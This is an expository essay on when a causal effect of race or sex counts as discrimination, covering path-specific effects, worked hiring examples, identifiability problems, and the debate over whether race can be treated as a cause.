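# When a Causal Effect of Race or Sex Counts as Discrimination

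## The gap between measuring an effect and calling it unfair

Employers, lenders, universities and courts make decisions whose results often differ by race or sex. Since about 2000, statisticians and computer scientists have developed ways to estimate how much of the difference race or sex itself causes, and through which intermediate steps. These estimates don't show whether any of those steps is unfair, and philosophers, lawyers and the inventors of the methods disagree about how to decide that.

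Suppose a construction company and an accounting firm give their applicants the same fitness test. Women pass it less often than men, and in each firm the test lowers women's hiring rate by ten percentage points. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use this pair of jobs to make a point about their method. They write that a fitness test may be appropriate for physically demanding work such as construction and inappropriate for a desk job such as accounting, so the path from sex to test result to hiring may or may not be discriminatory. Most people would excuse the construction company and blame the accounting firm, even though the two estimates are identical, because they know something about the jobs that the estimates don't include.

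### The vocabulary of paths

Sex is here the *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic on which unequal treatment is morally or legally suspect. A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The same graph serves for both firms:

```
sex ───> test result ───> hiring decision
 │                               ^
 └───────────────────────────────┘
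```

A *path* is a chain of arrows from the attribute to the decision, and this graph has two. One runs through the test result, which is therefore a *mediator*. The other goes directly from sex to the decision, as it would if a manager simply preferred men.

The *total effect* is the whole effect of sex on hiring, through both paths. The *direct effect* runs through the arrow that bypasses the test. It is how much the decision would change if the firm treated a woman's application as a man's while her test result stayed the same. The *indirect effect* is how much the decision would change if women had the test results they would have had as men, while the firm's attitude to women stayed the same. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, gave these ideas a general mathematical form and extended them to any chosen set of paths. The resulting *path-specific effect*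 is how much the decision would change if a change in the attribute travelled only along the chosen paths.

Pearl's usual example of why to separate a total effect into paths is a birth-control pill. The pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. These two influences oppose each other, so the total effect could be close to zero even though the pill is dangerous in itself. The same thing can happen in hiring. *PopResume* (2026), an audit of AI systems that score résumés, reports cases in which an auditor looking only at the total effect would have cleared a system with substantial effects along separate paths.

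### From comparing groups to comparing paths

Early research on fair algorithms mostly compared groups. Researchers asked, for example, whether a system selected equal shares of men and women or made equally many mistakes about each. These measures are convenient because they require only a record of who got what. In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu traces the habit of comparing groups to US litigation over *disparate impact*, the legal category for a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification.

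Raw comparisons between groups can also miss a bias completely. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of an invented system that decides which teachers to fire, and considers whether it penalises teachers who started the year with a weak class. The system fires 5.8 per cent of those teachers and 5.8 per cent of the teachers with strong classes, so the raw comparison shows no bias. But in rich neighbourhoods it fires a quarter of the teachers who get a weak class. Few teachers there get one, which keeps the group average down. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13 per cent of them, compared with about 4 per cent if every teacher had a strong one. The raw comparison misses this difference because the neighbourhood affects both which class a teacher gets and whether the system fires them, so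 its effect is mixed with that of the class.

More data of the same kind would not always help. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two scenarios from earlier work that produce identical data but have different social meanings. In one, the attribute affects the prediction only through a variable that people might accept as a legitimate basis for it. In the other, the attribute also affects the prediction by a route that bypasses that variable. No criterion computed from the data alone can distinguish the two, so an analyst has to add assumptions about what causes what, which a causal graph can record.

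This is a good argument for looking at causes, but causes alone don't settle whether a decision is unfair. As Hu describes it, people using the newer approach try to determine whether race is "inappropriately" affecting the decision, and which effects are inappropriate is a moral question.

### Discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths

Nabi and Shpitser propose defining discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome along certain "disallowed" causal pathways. Their definition generalises Pearl's treatment of hiring. Pearl observed that hiring lawsuits do not target the effect of sex on applicants' qualifications, or the effect of qualifications on hiring, and concluded that only the direct effect of sex matters. Nabi and Shpitser allow that an indirect path may be objectionable too. In a second construction example, sex affects both an applicant's score on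 a strength test and the number of children she has. They accept the path through the strength test but reject both the direct path and the path through children, arguing that women's careers should not suffer because they bear children.

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) makes the closest earlier proposal, using bank loans as its example. It classifies an arrow from race straight to the loan decision as direct discrimination. It classifies a path through the applicant's zip code as indirect discrimination, because that path reproduces redlining, the practice of refusing credit by neighbourhood. It calls a path through income explainable, since a bank can reasonably refuse a loan to someone with a low income.

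These judgments all sound right, but they don't follow from the mathematics. Zhang and colleagues assume a list of attributes whose use nobody could objectively justify, and their algorithm takes that list as an input. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue" and treat human intuition as the gold standard for judging whether an approach is fair. They apply the same view to affirmative action, suggesting that a university might *increase* the effect of race along a set of "valid paths", which could include the direct path. So the direct path from race to the decision, which is the plainest case of discrimination in hiring, may be acceptable in admissions under the same method.

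The paper also seems to illustrate this gap by accident. It treats the path through the strength test as acceptable and the other two paths as unacceptable, but its formula for the effect that the employer should minimise is the one for the path through the strength test. This is presumably a slip. The formula is valid, so an estimator built on it would run without raising an error and remove the wrong effect.

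One could judge the paths from the attribute to the decision by a default rule, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe two. A sceptic treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a variable whose dependence on the attribute people accept as non-discriminatory. A benevolent observer allows every path unless it passes through a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about the attribute and can stand in for it, as a first name can for sex. The choice of default determines who must make the case when a path is in doubt. Someone must still decide which variables are acceptable and which are proxies, and Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a fuller treatment would judge the legitimacy of each path, which they call tedious.

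Nine years later, work on causal fairness still relies on people to decide which causal paths are permissible. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) starts from a graph whose paths are already labeled allowed or not allowed. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary that discusses fairness in testing, says that "substantive and normative judgments" should justify the permissible paths and leaves those judgments to the people who know the test and its purpose. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) says that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible.

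This division of labour is sensible up to a point, because a statistician has no special authority on how strong a builder needs to be. But "the domain" is often the institution whose decisions are in question. An accounting firm that decides which of its own causal paths are fair can clear itself by declaring the fitness test legitimate. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu calls deciding which effects are unfair the "central normative task" of the approach, and thinks that neither causal reasoning nor bare moral intuition gives much guidance on it.

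### What the word "discrimination" already assumes

Part of the confusion arises because "discrimination" has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* begins with a generic definition on which something is discriminatory if it disadvantages a person because of a trait they have. This concept is *descriptive*. It leaves open whether the treatment is wrong, so discrimination can be permissible. On a *moralised* concept, discrimination is wrong by definition. Zhang and colleagues use a moralised concept when they define discrimination as "unjustified distinctions". Nabi and Shpitser in effect do too, because they disallow a causal path only if it is objectionable.

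Philosophers have proposed intermediate positions. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen includes a social pattern of harmful or disrespectful acts in his definition of discrimination, so that meeting the definition is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness". Benjamin Eidelson prefers to keep the definition strictly separate from moral judgement. He argues that if people narrow the definition to cover only the cases they find objectionable, they bring in moral assumptions that no one has examined.

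Eidelson's worry fits the technical literature fairly well. Nabi and Shpitser apply their method to COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They assume, "for illustration", that it is fair to use prior convictions, even if race influences them. They then estimate the direct effect of race in an approximation of the score and conclude that the company's model is probably "severely discriminatory". The estimate may be sound, but the conclusion depends on an assumption about which causal paths are fair, which they made only for the sake of an example. A reader who sees only the conclusion would not know this.

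Even the descriptive concept of discrimination requires more than a number, because it contains the words "because of", which can refer to motives or to causes. Suppose an employer never thinks about race but hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black than white people have one. The rule discriminates by race if "because of race" refers to whatever causally explains the disadvantage, but not if it refers to the employer's motives. A path-specific effect fits the causal reading, so someone who holds the motivational reading can accept the estimate and still deny that there was discrimination.

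Illegality is also distinct from unfairness, and neither implies the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moral theories of discrimination, which are accountable to ordinary moral intuitions, from theories of antidiscrimination law, which are accountable to legal norms. A parent who bars a gay child from a family gathering may do something discriminatory and wrong, but employment and housing statutes don't cover it. Some US states prohibit discrimination based on past convictions and others do not, so the same hiring rule can be unlawful in one state and lawful in another, though it is presumably just as fair or unfair in both.

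### The decisions between an estimate and a verdict

Getting from the ten percentage points to a defensible verdict on either firm requires at least four decisions, some of which come before the estimate.

1. *What varies with the attribute.* To ask what would have happened to an applicant of another race, an analyst must say which other traits change along with race and which stay fixed. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, reanalyses an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. With all other traits equal there is no detectable preference. When associated traits vary with ethnicity as they do in society, there is one. Both are causal effects from the same experiment, and Leavitt regards the choice between them as substantive rather than statistical.

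2. *Which mediators the graph shows.* A direct effect is direct only relative to a graph. If the analyst deletes the test result from the diagram above, the builders' ten points become a direct effect of sex, and on Pearl's criterion the company has discriminated. An analyst who instead splits the result into a lifting score and a sprinting score may oblige the company to defend each separately, and it could well succeed with one and fail with the other.

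3. *Which paths are legitimate.* Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, point out that the same variable, such as education or neighbourhood, can figure as a legitimate mediator in one account and as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. They warn against confusing this kind of disagreement with doubt about a hidden common cause or about the direction of an arrow. Better data can sometimes remove those doubts. It is hard to see what data would show that accountants ought to pass a strength test.

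4. *How large an effect matters.* Zhang and colleagues leave the threshold to the user, and give as an example a difference of five percentage points, which they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. Nabi and Shpitser set bounds on the discrimination "we are willing to tolerate", and in their experiments they choose narrow ones without arguing for the figures. The right threshold probably depends on what makes discrimination wrong in the first place. If the wrong lies in harm that builds up over many small acts across a society, a one-point effect at a large employer may be serious and the same effect at a tiny firm negligible. If it lies in disrespect for the person, then a single woman whom the firm turned away because of her sex has a complaint, however small the average.

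## Measuring the effect along one path

A direct effect of sex on hiring depends on how often a firm would hire women if it treated them as men but their test results stayed the same. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but statisticians have notation that defines it exactly and theorems about when ordinary hiring records are enough to estimate it.

### Reading the formulas

Let A stand for the sensitive attribute, M for the mediator and Y for the decision, which is 1 if the firm hires the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Y(a) is the decision the firm would make if the attribute had the value a. The mixed case is

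```
Y(a, M(a'))
```

This is the decision that would be made if the attribute had the value a and the mediator had the value it would have under a'. If a is "man" and a' is "woman", the firm treats the applicant as a man, but she has the test result she would have as a woman. This is a *nested counterfactual*, because one counterfactual, M(a'), is inside another. It assumes that an applicant's sex can vary while her test result stays the same, which some scholars dispute.

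Nabi and Shpitser give a medical case in which someone could produce such a mixture in practice. Smoking exposes people to nicotine and smoke. If lung cancer comes from the smoke and not the nicotine, a person who uses a nicotine patch is exposed to nicotine like a smoker but has a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer.

The direct and indirect effects are differences between averages. Writing E[...] for an average over applicants:

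```
natural direct effect   = E[Y(a, M(a'))] − E[Y(a')]
natural indirect effect = E[Y(a', M(a))] − E[Y(a')]
```

With the same values as before, the first line is how much women's hiring rate would rise if only the firm's treatment of them changed, and the second is how much it would rise if only their test results changed.

"Natural" means that each applicant keeps her own value of the mediator. If the analyst gives everyone the same value instead, the result is a *controlled direct effect*. In *The Mediation Formula*, Pearl (2011) compares this to testing an employer for bias with application forms that all list the same schooling and skills.

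For a path-specific effect, every variable behaves as if the attribute were a along the chosen paths and a' along the others. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) gives a procedure for writing the formula, starting at the decision and working backwards through its direct causes. If a cause's arrow is not on a chosen path, the cause takes the value it would have under a'. If the arrow is on a chosen path and the cause is the attribute itself, its value is a. If the cause is a mediator, the same procedure applies to the mediator's own causes.

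Suppose a firm looks at a strength test T and a work history H. The effect along the path through the test is

```
E[Y(a', T(a), H(a'))] − E[Y(a')]
```

This is how much women's hiring rate would rise if they had the test results they would have had as men, but their work histories and the firm's treatment of them stayed the same. If steady site work also makes people stronger, so that work history affects test results, T(a) becomes T(a, H(a')), the test result of a man with a woman's work history.

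### A firm whose paths add up

Suppose a construction firm hires applicants with a base probability of 0.10. Passing a strength test raises that probability by 0.40, an unbroken work history raises it by 0.20, and being a woman lowers it by 0.05. Eighty per cent of men and 50 per cent of women pass the test. Sixty per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have an unbroken work history.

```
men:    0.10 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60        = 0.54
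women:  0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.31
```

The gap is 23 percentage points. We can measure the effect along one path by changing only one input in the women's line. With men's test results, women's hiring rate would be 43 per cent, so the effect through the test is 12 points. With men's work histories, it would be 37 per cent, so the effect through work history is 6 points. Without the penalty, it would be 36 per cent, so the direct effect is 5 points. The three effects add up to the whole gap.

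The analyst gets the same numbers, with the signs reversed, by starting from the men's line and changing one component at a time to the women's. So for this firm, it is reasonable to attribute 5 of the 23 points to the direct path, whether or not the other 18 are fair.

### A firm whose paths don't add up

Suppose the firm drops the flat penalty but gives women half as much credit for passing the test, perhaps because the manager thinks women who pass were lucky. A pass earns a man 0.40 and a woman 0.20. Women's hiring rate falls to 26 per cent and the gap grows to 28 points.

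The direct effect now depends on whether the analyst starts with men or women. If the firm treated men as women and their test results stayed the same, their hiring rate would fall from 54 to 38 per cent. If it treated women as men, their rate would rise from 26 to 36 per cent. The discount lowers the hiring chance of anyone who passes by 20 points and doesn't affect anyone who fails. Since 80 per cent of men pass but only 50 per cent of women do, the same discount would lower men's hiring rate by 16 points (80 per cent of 20), compared with 10 points for women (50 per cent of 20).

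| Path | From woman to man | From man to woman |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 16 |
| Through the test | 6 | 12 |
| Through work history | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 22 | 34 |
| Actual gap | 28 | 28 |

Neither column adds up to the gap. In the column that starts from women, the effect through the test is the gain from more passes at half credit, and the direct effect is the gain from raising their existing passes to full credit. Neither effect includes the gain from raising the extra passes to full credit, which is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 points. In the column that starts from men, both effects include those 6 points, so the sum counts them twice.

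The effects add up to the total if the analyst takes the direct effect from one column and the indirect effects from the other, since 10 + 12 + 6 and 16 + 6 + 6 both equal 28. Pearl proved that this works in general. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect with the attribute already switched, so their two effects always add up to the total. This is a valid choice, but readers who see only one sum may not realize that another split, with a different direct effect, was equally available.

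Pearl gives a medical example with a larger mismatch. A drug raises the cure rate by 46 percentage points. Its direct effect is 32 points, and its effect through an enzyme it stimulates is only 3.5. The other 10.5 points arise because the drug works better when the enzyme is present, so they don't belong to either path alone.

### Why a path has no single contribution

Weinberger (2022) argues in *Path-Specific Discrimination* that a path-specific effect is the result of transmitting a particular change in the attribute along some paths but not others, rather than an independent contribution to the total effect. Changing the attribute from black to white can have a different effect from changing it from white to black, so a path's "contribution" is ambiguous.

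At the half-credit firm, 10 and 16 are both correct direct effects, and the gap is 28 in either case. One expert witness could therefore testify that the direct path accounts for 36 per cent of the gap, and another that it accounts for 57 per cent, even though they agree about every fact.

The ambiguity also affects predictions about remedies. Pearl writes that if the direct effect of sex is 20 per cent of the total, making hiring blind to sex would remove 20 per cent of the disparity. This reasoning holds for the firm with the flat penalty, where blind hiring would remove 5 of the 23 points. In the half-credit firm, the reduction depends on which rule the firm would apply to everyone. If every pass earns 0.40, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 18. If every pass earns 0.20, it shrinks to 12, but only because the firm hires fewer men.

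Weinberger also asks whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects, a question other writers have mostly not addressed. Suppose the half-credit firm operates in a town where no woman has ever passed the strength test. The firm's decisions would be the same if it treated the women there as men, since none of them has a pass for it to discount. So the direct effect for women is zero, but the arrow from sex to the decision remains, and the first woman to pass will get half credit.

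Pearl describes a medical case with the same structure. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because that effect is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level of zero. The drug would still work for someone who took aspirin anyway.

I expect most people would call the firm's rule discriminatory even before a woman passes the test, which favours linking discrimination to paths. But no woman in that town has lost a job because of the rule, so a court would have nobody to compensate. The effect matters more for deciding compensation.

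An average effect can also be close to zero even when a path causes a lot of harm. Pearl mentions employers who prefer men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones. These preferences could cancel out in the average, even though they lead employers to turn away both men and women because of their sex.

### Which direction a complaint calls for

Suppose a woman sues the half-credit firm after it rejects her. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court, as do Nabi and Shpitser. The court said the central question is whether the employer would have taken the same action if the employee had been of a different race, sex and so on "and everything else had been the same". Here, the woman's test result and work history stay as they are, and only the firm's treatment of her changes. On average this gives the 10 points, not the 16.

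Nabi and Shpitser translate the ruling this way. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger does the same, asking whether a black applicant would have been more likely to get the job if she had not been black but had the qualifications she has as a result of being black. Pearl applies his formula to the same ruling but starts with men. His direct effect is how much men's hiring would fall if employers treated their applications as though they were women's, which would be 16 points here. She isn't complaining about that loss.

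Even the 10 points are an average over women who passed and women who failed. The discount lowered the chance of a job by 20 points for a woman who passed and not at all for a woman who failed. An individual claim therefore requires the complainant's own test result as well as the right direction. An expert who gives the court only the average will understate the harm to a complainant who passed and overstate it for one who failed.

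The 16-point figure is still useful for planning. If a training scheme raised women's pass rate to 80 per cent, the discount would lower women's hiring rate by 16 points. The scheme would raise their hiring rate by 6 points, compared with 12 at a firm that gave them full credit.

A formal criterion can settle the choice of direction implicitly. Zhang and colleagues say there is direct discrimination if the effect of either switch, from woman to man or from man to woman, exceeds a threshold. Their formula counts increases in the chance of a favourable decision, so the two values for the half-credit firm are +10 and −16, and only the first can exceed a positive threshold. The second switch is there to detect discrimination against men. With a threshold of 12 points, the firm would pass their test.

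This seems right for complaints by the women who actually applied, but Zhang and colleagues don't argue for it. In *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, Weinberger (2024) says we still need "sustained philosophical analysis" of which effects are relevant and whether path-specific effects are the right measure.

### When the data are not enough

So far the firm's hiring rule has been known, but an outsider has only records of who applied, their test results and histories, and who got a job. An effect is *identifiable* if such records, together with the causal graph, determine its value.

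Nobody ever observes Y(man, M(woman)), so an analyst has to assemble it from people who do exist. When there are no hidden common causes, the formula is

```
E[Y(a, M(a'))] = sum over m of E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a')
```

The formula averages the hiring rates of actual men at each value of the mediator, weighted by how often women have that value. This works only if men's hiring rate at a given value is a good guide to how often the firm would hire women with that value if it treated them as men.

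Comparing men and women with the same value of the mediator can mislead when the mediator and the decision have *hidden common causes*. Suppose some applicants know a site foreman who keeps them in steady work and also recommends them to the hiring manager, but the records don't show who these applicants are. Women find it harder to keep an unbroken work history, so the women who have one may be more likely than the men to know a foreman. Among applicants with unbroken histories, the women's better connections can then conceal a penalty for being a woman. Pearl points out that such a comparison can also produce a difference where there is no direct effect.

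A randomised experiment wouldn't solve this by itself. To measure a natural direct effect without further assumptions, a researcher would have to observe the same person's mediator under one value of the attribute and then their outcome under the other, which is impossible. Chiappa and Gillam suggest that researchers could instead use a statistical model to infer information about the hidden variable from the observed data. That may be worth trying, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions about a variable that nobody has recorded.

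*A variable shared by chosen and unchosen paths* causes trouble even when the records contain everything relevant. Suppose that work history affects hiring in two ways: the manager looks at it, and steady site work makes people more likely to pass the test. An analyst wants the effect that runs from sex to history to test to hiring, without the effect of the manager looking at history. The formula needs

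```
Y(woman, H(woman), T(woman, H(man)))
```

The same applicant must have a woman's work history when the manager reads her file and a man's work history when she takes the test. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains why statisticians call a variable like work history a *recanting witness*. It has to block the attribute's effect along one path and then let it through along another, like a witness who changes her story.

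Suppose, for example, that the firm hires any woman who has passed the test or has an unbroken history. Women with an unbroken history pass 85 per cent of the time and other women 35 per cent, which gives the usual 50 per cent overall. As before, 30 per cent of women have an unbroken history, and 60 per cent would have one if they had been men. The records don't show how many women belong to both groups.

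If every woman with an unbroken history would also have had one as a man, the effect along the chosen path is 15 points. If a woman's history is unrelated to the one she would have had as a man, the effect is 21 points. If no woman with an unbroken history would have had one as a man, it is 30 points. All three possibilities produce the same records. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) says that such effects are in general impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions about how the data arose. One sufficient assumption is that the firm simply adds up points, as it did in the original example. If a pass added 0.40, the effect would be 6 points however the two histories were related.

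Pearl noticed in 2001 that some path-specific effects have this problem but left open which ones, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered that in 2005. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) states their result that, in graphs where the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent, an effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

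So a moral judgement can determine whether a measurement is possible. If an analyst judges both paths through work history legitimate, or both illegitimate, the hiring records determine their joint effect. If the analyst takes the reasonable view that work history may legitimately matter through strength but not through the manager's opinion of career breaks, no number of hiring records can determine the effect of either path without a further assumption.

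The effect along the path from sex to the test that bypasses history is easier to measure, because history can keep the value it would have for a woman throughout. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists the requirements for estimating this effect when history is on record. There must be both men and women among applicants of every background, the relevant pairs of variables must have no hidden common causes, and certain variables must be independent across different counterfactual worlds. The last requirement is hard to check because it concerns what the same person would do in two situations, only one of which ever occurs.

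### Repairing the graph

When a recanting witness makes an effect impossible to estimate, Zhang and colleagues propose deleting arrows into the decision until no objectionable path runs through the shared variable, and then continuing with the altered graph. They reason that an organisation may want to be sure it isn't discriminating even if it can't measure the amount of discrimination, and that the existence of an objectionable path is already a warning.

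Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". If the original graph accurately described the hiring process, the altered one doesn't, and a decision that is fair under the altered graph may be unfair in the real world. The manager would still be reading work histories after the analyst deleted the arrow. Nabi and Shpitser would rather have a method fail today, and wait for a better one, than use a bad correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

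I think they are right about measurement. Deleting an arrow can be a sensible plan for a future hiring system, if that system really ignores the variable, but it doesn't measure what the present system is doing.

Nabi and Shpitser suggest three alternatives that don't change the graph. The analyst can try to record the hidden common cause, or something that closely tracks it. When neither is possible, it may help to find a larger set of paths whose joint effect is identifiable, and to use that joint effect as an upper limit on the effect of interest. They note that the effects along the different paths must have the same sign, since otherwise they could cancel out.

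Even when two paths have effects of the same sign, the effect along one can be larger than their joint effect. In the firm that accepts either a pass or an unbroken history, both paths through history raise women's hiring, and their joint effect is 19.5 points. Yet the path through the test could have an effect of 21 or even 30 points by itself, because a woman who already has one credential gains nothing from the other.

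Finally, Nabi and Shpitser suggest calculating a range for the effect. That firm's records place the effect between 15 and 30 points, so an auditor who tolerates no more than 10 can conclude that the effect is too large. When Nabi and Shpitser wrote, researchers had worked out such ranges for some direct effects but not for path-specific effects in general.

These conditions may fail more often than researchers expect. Many papers on causal fairness test their methods on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records on income. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate that sex has a direct effect of 2.5 points on having a high income and an effect of 17.5 points through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser also used it, with a graph that includes two hidden common causes. They used an extension of the recanting-witness test to hidden causes, which Makhlouf and colleagues describe, and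 concluded that the effect they wanted was identifiable. But *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) finds that the Adult data violate a condition needed to guarantee that the effects in Nabi and Shpitser's experiment, and in a later one by Chiappa, are identifiable.

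## Deciding what belongs to the attribute and what is separate from it

To calculate direct and indirect effects, an analyst switches the sensitive attribute from one value to another. When the attribute is race, it isn't obvious what the switch changes. An analyst who imagines a Black applicant as white could keep her name, college and neighbourhood the same, or replace them with ones typical of white applicants. These two comparisons can give different effects. So the analyst has to decide what counts as part of race before asking which paths are fair, and that decision is partly moral.

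Scholars usually use résumé experiments to argue about what belongs to an attribute and what is separate from it. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés, randomly giving each a name that sounds either Black or white. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks, and that a better résumé made more difference under a white-sounding name. Hardly anyone in this debate doubts that the experiment is evidence of discrimination, but scholars disagree about whether the experimenters changed race or something else when they changed the name.

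### Two graphs of the same facts

Suppose that race affects wages partly because the labour market is segmented, so that Black and white workers tend to end up in different kinds of job. Lily Hu draws this in two ways in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020):

```
Simple graph

race ───> wages

Complex graph

race ───> position in segmented labour market ───> wages
 │                                                   ^
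 └───────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

An analyst who draws the simple graph can still accept that the segmentation exists. She may treat it as part of how race affects wages and leave it in the background, as people do with oxygen when they say that striking a match causes fire. But the choice of graph changes the direct effect. If race lowers Black workers' pay by four dollars an hour, and three of those dollars come from the kinds of job they can get, the direct effect is four dollars in the simple graph and one dollar in the complex graph. Two analysts who agree about every cause would therefore report very different amounts of discrimination if they equate it with the direct effect.

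The complex graph gives more information than the simple one. When the effects add up, an analyst can recover the four dollars from the complex graph but not the one dollar from the simple graph. A statistician could therefore prefer the complex graph and find the smaller effect familiar, since adding variables to a model often shrinks the estimated effect of race. The extra detail is a good reason to publish the complex graph, but it doesn't justify calling the one dollar discrimination and the other three something else. An analyst could also keep adding mediators, such as schooling, neighbourhood and contact with the police, until the direct effect vanished. Hu notes that opposing experts in discrimination cases mostly agree about how to do the statistics and disagree about what to include.

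It would help to define a direct effect as something more than what remains after subtracting the other effects. Social scientists usually say it is racial animus, a dislike of people of a certain race. Hu doubts that any experiment can isolate it. Strictly speaking, a résumé experiment with the names Jamal and Greg shows a dislike of people named Jamal. If Katies got more callbacks than Claires, nobody would infer animus against Claires, because nobody thinks of Claires as a group that suffers discrimination. Inferring racial animus from a difference in callbacks between names therefore requires knowledge about society that the difference doesn't contain.

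Hu also argues that the experimenters made a moral judgement when they chose what to keep equal. They gave Jamal and Greg the same qualifications but didn't match their favourite colours or pets, presumably because equal qualifications entitle people to equal treatment and a difference in pets wouldn't justify unequal treatment. This is a little unfair to the experimenters, because they had a simpler reason to match the résumés, which are all that employers see at this stage. But that reason doesn't explain why they matched the colleges instead of giving Jamal a college that more Black applicants attend.

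### The argument that race cannot vary alone

The complex graph treats a worker's position in the labour market as separate from her race, so that one could change while the other stayed the same. Hu doubts this at the end of an essay in Phenomenal World. Researchers estimate, for example, how many police killings of Black people would remain if Black and white people had the same incomes. Hu asks why anyone should expect race to work the same way, or being Black to be the same thing, in that world.

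The property Hu doubts is called *modularity*. A variable is modular if someone could change it without the act itself changing the other variables in the model, though they may still change as a consequence. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with a bird that pecks at anything red. The colour of an object and the bird's pecking are modular, because one can paint the object without touching the bird. But an object's being red and its being crimson are not modular, because turning a crimson object blue also stops it being crimson.

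Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann developed an argument from modularity that goes roughly as follows:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if someone treats her worse than others and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it can vary while the other variables in the model stay as they are.
3. Race is a social construct. Names, schools, neighbourhoods and jobs partly make up the racial categories, so nobody can change race and leave all of these alone.
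4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, separates this from the practical difficulty that nobody can change a driver's race in the middle of a traffic stop. Experimenters can get round that by changing what the decision-maker sees. Eddie Murphy did so in a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, putting on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann's complaint is that race becomes a clean experimental treatment only if the researcher reduces it to outward signs such as skin colour or a name. In Kohler-Hausmann's view the racial categories are the product of slavery, colonisation, immigration law, Jim Crow and segregated housing and schools, and the signs matter only because of that history. (Kohler-Hausmann also holds that "discrimination" describes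 and condemns at once, so that no measured effect could establish it alone.)

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses an imaginary society described by Kohler-Hausmann. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement when a Royal approaches. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who reported that capes make people step into the road would miss that people are making way for Royals and use the cape only to recognise them. Weinberger agrees, but observes that lending a commoner a cape and stick would still be a good way to test whether Royals get special treatment on pavements.

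Most of the dispute is about step 3, which depends on a *thick* view of social construction. On this view, social facts about a person, such as her job and housing, partly make up her race. On a *thin* view, society has made ancestry and appearance important, but ancestry and appearance alone determine a person's race. If the thin view is right, a person's neighbourhood is separate from her race, however strongly the two are correlated, and the argument fails.

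The thick view seems to imply that people can change their race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can contribute to a person's race without being enough to change it. Cases where people pass as another race don't clearly favour either view. Mossé and colleagues think the thin view struggles with these cases, but Weinberger reports a nearly opposite argument from the philosopher Ron Mallon. A person passes when the signs by which others judge her race don't match the facts that determine it. This mismatch is easy to describe on a thin view but impossible to describe on a view that identifies race with its social effects, because someone who passes successfully gets those effects.

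Step 3 also moves rather quickly from a claim about categories to a claim about individual cases. Even if names like Jamal are part of what being Black means in the United States, an experimenter may still be able to change the name on a résumé without changing much else. Weinberger grants that race and qualifications *might* be inseparable, but thinks this doesn't show that they are, or that nothing else is separable from race. In some settings, race and qualifications may be independent enough that treating them as separate is a useful idealisation, just as a scientist studying a small system can usually ignore the rest of the universe.

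Even if the argument succeeds, résumé experiments can still be used to detect discrimination. Weinberger reads Kohler-Hausmann as accepting that they detect it but rejecting the usual explanation of why they do.

### Changing what the employer perceives

D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin avoid the problem of changing an applicant's race by treating *perceived* race as the cause. They ask what the same employer would have done if they had believed the applicant was white. This approach fits the résumé experiment well, since the applicants were fictitious and had no race. Many researchers have adopted it.

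Weinberger objects that perceived race can't replace race in a graph of hiring, because race may also affect hiring through qualifications. If earlier discrimination kept an applicant out of good schools, the present employer's perception of her race has nothing to do with that. Greiner and Rubin also tie each claim of discrimination to a particular decision-maker and the moment when that person first perceives the applicant's race. Nobody needs these details, or the number of people on the hiring committee, to interpret a callback gap.

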